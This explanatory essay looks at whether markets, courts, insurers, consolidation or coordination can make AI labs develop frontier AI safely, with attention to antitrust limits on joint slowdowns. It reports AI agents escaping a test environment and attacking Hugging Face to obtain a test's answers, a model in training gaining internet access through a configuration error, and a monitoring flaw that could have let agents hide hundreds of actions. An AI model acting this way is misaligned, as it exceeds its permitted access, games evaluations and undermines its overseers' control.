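In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that up to 700 agents had taken part and that they had stolen no critical data, the Finnish site ETN reported in *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

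OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). OpenAI's accounts are private, but the rapid growth of Codex, its programming tool, suggests that its revenue didn't fall afterwards.

OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave, because the agents had attacked somebody else. A business that wanted a capable agent might even have been impressed. Customers also knew only part of what had happened. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff failed to notice the attack for several days. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" of other possible incidents, as quoted in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), a hostile account by a long-standing critic. Customers who chose a supplier in August did not have that information.

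Dozens of other companies, led by Nvidia, responded to the attack by forming an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence, rather than shunning OpenAI. Many also signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, and OpenAI signed it too.

Hugging Face even switched to an open model with fewer safeguards because, Wolf said, the safety restrictions on closed models had stopped his staff from analysing the attack. They had a good reason to switch, but an attacker would prefer the same model. The labs that took more care over cyber misuse lost this customer's business.

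Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million equalled about two days of OpenAI's revenue at the rate Altman had forecast for the end of 2025, and a thousandth of what Alphabet's shareholders lost on paper after the company made a mistake about a telescope.

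OpenAI became more cautious and held back a model in September, but this was more likely due to fear of a worse accident and pressure from governments and its own staff than to lost sales.

### What courts can do

Courts can help people who aren't customers, and customers who didn't realise that a product was harming them. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Google had recently hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

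The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. That November Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms.

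The lawsuits probably contributed to the new age limit, though politicians and regulators were also pressing the company. The settlement came almost two years after the boy's death. Its terms are secret, so other developers and their insurers can't tell how much such a harm costs, which weakens the deterrent.

Lawsuits can cost a lab a lot of money when the law sets damages for the harm. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue for the year, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the authors didn't have to prove how much they had lost, and Anthropic's own records showed which books it had taken.

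The victim of an AI agent is in a much weaker position. American computer-crime law mostly covers intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. A victim would probably have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, which would be hard because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its testing and there is no settled standard for what a careful lab would have done.

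### When insurers can act as regulators

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, require specific precautions, or refuse cover. It can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly support an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells insurance for AI, though he says the company did not fund the research.

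Insurers work best as regulators when accidents are common enough for them to price the risk, when they can observe how careful a customer is, and when the damage is large but affordable. They add less when a company's own customers are the victims, because losing those customers already punishes the company. Insurers could therefore add the most when AI companies harm outsiders, but many of the disasters people fear from AI are hard to insure.

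Some losses are too large to insure. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover at any price. America's nuclear operators have about $16 billion from their own policies and a shared fund, while the Japanese government in 2016 put the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at nearly $190 billion. Ordinary policies cap each claim, and they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which together make up much of what an AI catastrophe might involve. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true amount was much lower.

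Other losses are too rare for insurers to price fairly, and some have never happened at all. If several insurers guess, the one that most underestimates the danger will offer the lowest price and win the business. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in two centuries. That makes them more far-sighted than most start-ups, but it gives them little reason to study a disaster they expect once in a thousand years.

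The harm a company causes can also exceed everything the company is worth. Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion, including its expected profits, and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A $1 billion precaution that halves that chance would save society $5 billion on average, so the lab should take it. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save its owners only $250 million on average, and they have no financial reason to pay for it.

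The lab has no reason to buy insurance against the rest of the damage either, since it would never have to pay for that damage. A law could require the lab to buy this insurance. If the insurer judged the risk correctly, the precaution would cut the price of $20 billion of extra cover by $100 million. The lab would save $350 million in total, still much less than $1 billion.

Compulsory insurance works better when the damage is smaller. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a rule that made oil and gas producers in Texas buy insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of them left the market at once. These were mostly small firms, which were more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution then fell sharply. The rule did not affect output at the largest fifth of producers, which could already pay for the damage they caused.

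An AI company's size also affects how much it has to lose. In 2025, Trout thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt many AI start-ups, but not Google or Microsoft. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, so its owners now have a great deal to lose. Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that an inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He put more weight on overconfident founders, safety research that helps rivals as much as the lab that funds it, and the damage one lab's accident would do to every lab's reputation.

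An insurer could help with these problems because it would have no stake in which lab won. Trout proposes requiring the leading labs to insure against catastrophic harm to outsiders, ideally through a single insurer that they jointly own. Each lab would then lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on high standards at every lab. He doubts the labs would do this unless the law required it. Even then, the insurer could not cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

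### Which harms meet the conditions

Bad advice best meets the four conditions and is the kind of harm Tsoy's model describes. Addictive design harms the buyer, but slowly and often in a way the buyer enjoys. Users who have grown attached to a chatbot or told it a lot about themselves also find it hard to leave.

When criminals misuse a model, the victims can't punish its developer by cancelling a subscription, and they may never learn which model the attacker used. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because users can sometimes remove their safeguards, as Perrigo notes. A developer that gives its model away may also have few paying customers to lose.

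If AI escaped human control on a large scale, none of the conditions would hold. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, come closer to meeting them because the victim can detect the attack and the company can afford to pay.

| Harm | Is it visible? | Does it fall on the buyer? | Is switching easy? | Can the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Usually, once the advice fails | Mostly | Yes for consumers, slower for businesses | Yes |
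| Addictive design | Slowly, and users may like it | Yes, and sometimes their families | Harder as attachment grows | Usually |
| Misuse by third parties | Often, but hard to trace to a model | Rarely | Victims have nothing to switch from | Not after a mass attack |
| Loss of control: limited incident | If the victim detects it or the lab admits it | Rarely | Victims have nothing to switch from | Yes |
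| Loss of control: catastrophe | Perhaps only when it is too late | On everyone | No | No |

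## Would fewer rivals, or an agreement among them, make development safer?

Where markets and courts can't prevent a disaster, it might help if fewer companies built frontier AI, so that each had less reason to hurry, or if the existing companies agreed to slow down together.

### The case for one project

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never used the clause. To do so, it would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and careful enough to be trusted, which the leaders of a lab are unlikely to believe.

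Others have wanted governments to merge AI developers. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American government project because he thought start-ups could not keep their secrets from foreign spies or be trusted with such a powerful weapon. He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead of China to have time to work on safety.

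A single project would have one less reason to hurry, because it would have no close rival. It would also have fewer copies of its models to protect and would avoid duplicating work. If three labs each spend $10 billion training similar models, one project could train the model for $10 billion and spend the other $20 billion on safety. But it could also spend all $30 billion on building a much stronger model quickly.

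The Manhattan Project shows how a project can outlast the rivalry that started it. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. His colleagues carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945. They had other reasons by then, including the war with Japan, but people working on a large project can usually find new reasons to continue it.

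### What a single project would lose

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argued against a single project, mainly because they worried it would concentrate power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI could do their work, the few people in charge of the only advanced system would need far less cooperation. Several projects of similar strength would make a coup harder. They also doubted that merging would end the race, since China might respond to a single American project by racing harder.

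OpenAI now argues for dispersion too. *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one "where power is broadly distributed", and *Introducing AI Futures* opposes letting one company or a small group of companies control the economy. These positions are reasonable, but they also suit OpenAI, which would have a lot to lose if a government backed a single project other than its own.

Rivals can also find each other's mistakes. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. A single project would have no rival model to compare with, so its staff might wrongly assume that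 all AI models share a flaw found in their own.

In the Soviet Union, one state system designed, built and ran the nuclear reactors. Tests in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers knew, but had not fixed the fault when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded three years later. No competitor could win customers by pointing out the fault, and no independent regulator could close the plants.

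Suppose each of five labs has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. Merging them would reduce the danger unless the loss of outside checks made the merged lab almost five times as accident-prone as each lab had been. That seems a large increase, so someone who worries only about accidents has a good case for fewer labs. The calculation leaves out the danger that the merged lab's leaders, or the government that owns it, misuse their position. People who disagree about concentration often rank these two dangers differently.

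### Stopping if the rival stops

An agreement could slow the race without putting one group in charge. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why firms that all want to stop might carry on.

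In one model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development by the leading firm creates a risk that both firms' profits end for good. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose another month of work carries a 3% chance of disaster, and would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival stood still. If the rival has stopped, the firm should stop too, because 2% more profit isn't worth a 3% chance of losing everything. If the rival is still working, stopping doesn't remove the danger, and it loses the firm customers. So each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the chance of disaster were 1%, each would keep working whatever the other did.

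If two firms see each other's decisions immediately, they will stop on their own before another month of development leaves them worse off. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh show that this also holds for more than two firms.

In the model, a monopolist would stop no later than competing firms, but in several versions it would stop only slightly earlier. This weakens the case for a single project, because it suggests that competitors who could see each other clearly might be almost as cautious as one firm. But a monopolist ignores the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so being almost as cautious as a monopolist is only limited reassurance.

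The result changes if a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a delay of uncertain length. If the delay is usually long, the firm that stops first loses customers for months while its rival's work still exposes it to disaster. Both firms may then never stop, and sooner or later the disaster happens. If the delay is usually short, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go too far while they wait for confirmation. How much too far they go is roughly proportional to the average delay.

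Whether firms stop also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that would never stop. If the suspicion is strong, each firm expects stopping to benefit a reckless rival, so two sensible firms race until disaster. With moderate suspicion, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With little suspicion, the chance that two sensible firms race forever is very small, and halving the odds that a rival is crazy cuts that chance by about three quarters.

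Up to a point, faster detection can even make things worse. When trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly see what its rival does is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping without waiting becomes the better choice only when detection is faster still.

### Why a moderate danger may not be enough

The first paper assumes that firms can't restart, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that they can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm that races, and the danger appears only when the leading firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle. Pacing means advancing just as fast as safety research. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately in this model, because a system that is already too strong stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

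Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a firm's profit rises 30% a year from its own progress if it races, and falls 20% a year from its rival's progress if the rival races. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Suppose also that firms value future profits about 15% less for each year they have to wait, and that the danger is the same however far ahead of safety they are. The table gives the value of each plan in years of today's profit.

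| Yearly danger if the firms outrun safety | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which plan is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Only pacing |

If racing carries a 3% annual chance of disaster, the expected gains from racing exceed the expected losses, so two firms race even though both understand the danger and could coordinate perfectly. Over twenty years, the chance of disaster is about 45%. At 10% a year, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by slowing down, because the rival creates the same danger alone. At 20%, that expectation is no longer believable, because a firm well ahead would slow down even if its rival kept racing, since the leader alone determines the danger and has some time before the rival catches up.

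If this is roughly right, voluntary restraint works worst for dangers that society would find intolerable but a profitable firm would accept. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is a few per cent should therefore be more doubtful that labs will slow down voluntarily than someone who thinks it is enormous. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms that also care about harm to outsiders would hold back sooner, but the model gives no reason to expect them to care enough.

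Faster safety research favours pacing because firms give up less by waiting, but it doesn't guarantee pacing. In one version, racing remains stable at some levels of danger even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

Agreements to pace development are harder to sustain because labs often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by letting a firm's progress become visible only after a fixed lag. A longer lag strengthens the incentive to cheat, because a firm that breaks an agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival can react.

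In 2026, labs showed caution by holding models back from the general market, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This reduces misuse by the public, but the lab can still use the model for research, and its rivals know less about how far ahead it is. An agreement based only on releases would not cover the work that matters most if AI is speeding up AI research.

### What the labs tried in autumn 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That summer Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge to slow down because it applied only if every rival did the same, and argued that one of them never would. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, such a pledge is an offer to stop only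 after a rival has stopped.

Amodei's September essay went further, arguing for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that within six to twelve months, stronger agents behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

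He proposed three steps. Labs would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman matched that commitment, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support.

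The delay in detecting a broken promise matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, and evaluators inside a lab could shorten it. There is some evidence that they find problems the company misses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

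The evaluators have less access than Amodei's essay described. Mowshowitz says that labs have let them in but stopped short of treating them like employees, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets. The risk to those secrets is a real drawback of the commitment. The expense is a smaller obstacle. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, the annual fee of $200 million is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate, but an evaluator that earns that much from a company has a reason not to annoy it.

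Eight days after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most capable models. A model in training had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed the work on 1 October.

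OpenAI has said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it hasn't said how large that cost was. The pause lasted 11 days, and sales continued during it, as did product releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The company has also acknowledged that when a safety restriction frees computing power, other work uses it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The pause probably made the company safer, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI can slow its overall progress.

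On 29 September, during OpenAI's pause, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which Trump described as agreeing to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force and does not limit how fast they develop AI. If auditors reported that every lab was following its own rules, the public would learn little about whether all the labs were moving too fast. Going by Gan's model, labs would also race harder once audits made racing feel safer.

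The idea of a speed limit came up again on 30 November, when Amodei asked Congress to write one into law. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a stronger one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the limit to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

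The wait would matter more as AI research sped up. If each generation of models takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait before researchers can use the newest one would lengthen the cycle by less than half, because they could still use older models in the meantime. If AI ever did all the work and finished a generation in ten days, the same wait would make each cycle seven times as long. The rule would therefore have little effect on today's pace, but it could stop a sudden acceleration, which is what Amodei fears most.

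He also wanted Congress to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, independent tests that could lead an agency to block a model, evaluators inside the labs, and stricter safety standards for more capable models. Covering internal use matters most, because the assessments would then include the hidden models in Fudenberg and Koh's second paper.

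Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work, and the same research often improves both safety and capability, since a method for making a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful.

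Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no incident had forced the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause, which followed a failure the company could hardly ignore.

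OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before a lab passes each limit. They suggested perplexity as a common measure, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

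Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to inflate by training a model for a particular exam. But labs would have to use the same secret test text and score it the same way, since models divide text into fragments differently. The score also mostly reflects pretraining, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would use other tests too, and it wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal gives no number for that limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty.

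OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, an example of the problem of slow detection, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity scores, which gives rivals something to respond to, though they have to trust the figures.

| Step | What it cost | What outsiders can check |
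|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Fees, staff time and some secrecy | Whatever the evaluators may see and publish |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | An unstated amount of progress | Only the company's account of what stopped |
| White House Accord | Little, since it has no legal force | Not the pace, which it doesn't limit |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Part of a lead of a few months at most | Neither the old start date nor the new one |
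| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of a new model's help with research | Nothing without access to internal work |
| Anthropic's hold on some general releases | Sales of its newest models | Whether a model is on sale |
| OpenAI's published perplexity scores | Commercially sensitive information | The scores, but not how the company obtained them |

The hold on releases is the easiest step to check, but it affects the hidden part of development least. Rivals cannot quickly confirm any step that slows internal research.

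Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's gains to self-improvement the day before Amodei's second essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick describing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September. Google was advertising the process that Amodei wanted to limit, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's September essay.

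Google's releases don't prove that it was racing, because it may have been pacing its internal work without saying so. But its rivals couldn't tell, and OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that month. Each lab could see the others releasing models but had no good evidence that they were holding back.

### What competitors may agree on

Even labs that trusted each other would face a legal problem in coordinating. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express.

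The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, above all agreements between competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit production. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. People who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

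Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s an American society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that the cheapest bidder might design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so competitors cannot justify an agreement to suspend it by arguing that it is harmful. AI labs that privately agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

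Two cases against carmakers show why the law is suspicious of agreements between rivals about technology. In 1969 the American government accused carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint slowdown in AI would be meant to protect the public rather than harm it, but it would also be an agreement between rivals to hold back technology, and a court can't easily tell whether safety is the real reason or an excuse.

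Competitors can legally lobby together, however. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that hurt trucking companies. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even though a private agreement to do the same might violate antitrust law.

| What labs might do together | Likely position in American law |
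|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a common speed limit | Lawful, even if it would hurt rivals |
| Share safety tests and warnings about attacks | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Write a safety standard through an open process | Usually lawful, but a court can examine the process |
| Refuse to release a model that fails a shared test | Uncertain, since it restricts what customers can buy |
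| Agree privately to a cap on training or a joint wait | Risky, since it resembles a limit on production |
| Agree on prices | Illegal |

Companies can also use safety standards to shut out rivals. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. AI labs that wrote a safety standard no open-weight model could meet might face a similar claim.

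A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust law, and neither does a rival that sees this and does the same. Firms coordinate this way in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing roughly the same. But each firm remains free to end its slowdown at any time.

The president's signature would not by itself protect a joint limit from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to raise prices. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it that way in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. The White House Accord therefore lacks a limit on the pace of development more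 because Trump opposes slowing down than because of antitrust law.

### Cartel, capture or caution?

Many critics think the labs want rules in order to protect themselves. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The American Conservative says pacing would produce a cartel, since new companies could not afford the paperwork. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow, who writes about monopoly power, among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

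The critics' stronger argument, compared with the one about paperwork, is that labs could profit from slowing down together. Models lose their value quickly. If every lab had to release new models half as often, each could sell a model for longer and train fewer of them. Customers would get weaker products but couldn't switch to a faster-moving supplier. Cartels usually restrict production to raise prices, and labs could benefit in much the same way by restricting improvement.

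Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objects that the company Amodei leads is winning it. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also rejects the comparison between evaluators and bank examiners, because examiners have a government behind them that can punish the bank.

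Amodei's November proposal answers part of this. It would let agencies block a model, a power that someone who only wanted a seal of approval would not ask for. He also opposes both a federal law that would stop states from going further and legal immunity for companies that obey the rules, two protections that firms seeking shelter from competition and lawsuits usually want. Leading the Future, the political group backed by Andreessen's firm, wants a single light federal rule instead. Some of the industry's richest investors are spending heavily to prevent regulation, which would be odd if it mainly benefited the biggest labs, though many of these investors own shares in smaller companies.

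The proposed wait could also hurt the leader most. Anthropic's own version applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so a lab that is catching up would not have to wait. If Congress copied that wording, the rule would narrow the gap between labs, whereas a rule that applied to every large model would tend to preserve the labs' current ranking.

Much of the argument about regulatory capture is about which developers the rules should cover. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first major bill on frontier AI, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. He objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The law he signed in 2025 kept the 10²⁶ figure and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported exempting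 smaller companies from those duties.

Thresholds based on training cost or revenue can both miss dangerous models. A limit based on training cost goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. If computing prices fell 30% a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million five years later. Distillation can also make a small model more capable than its training cost suggests. A limit based on revenue exempts rich companies that sell nothing yet, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. Raising either threshold would answer the charge of regulatory capture by sparing more newcomers, but it would also exempt a larger number of dangerous models.

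A size threshold also leaves the dispute over open-weight models unsettled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't make anyone wait 60 days before using the model for research, and it can't withdraw the model if a test later reveals a problem. A strict rule could in effect ban the largest open models, which would help the closed labs that compete with their developers. The rule also has a real safety purpose, because users can strip out an open model's safeguards. Lawmakers could write duties that apply before publication, but the developer would have to find every serious danger in advance.

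Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raised a different objection, quoted by Freedom Bunker. He argued that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives this objection weight, since Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. Officials who could block a model on safety grounds could use the same power against a company they disliked. Courts offer some protection, and Congress could give the power to an independent agency that must publish its reasons.

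Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but suspects that an unwilling lab could satisfy any regulator's requirements on paper. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats an international agreement as the larger goal but suggests that starting with American rules may be more realistic.

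A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after the two groups that gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, opposed limits on them for years, then supported international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes. Historians still argue about how much profit influenced the change. The treaty governments signed in 1987 restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that refused to join, so a country gained little by staying out.
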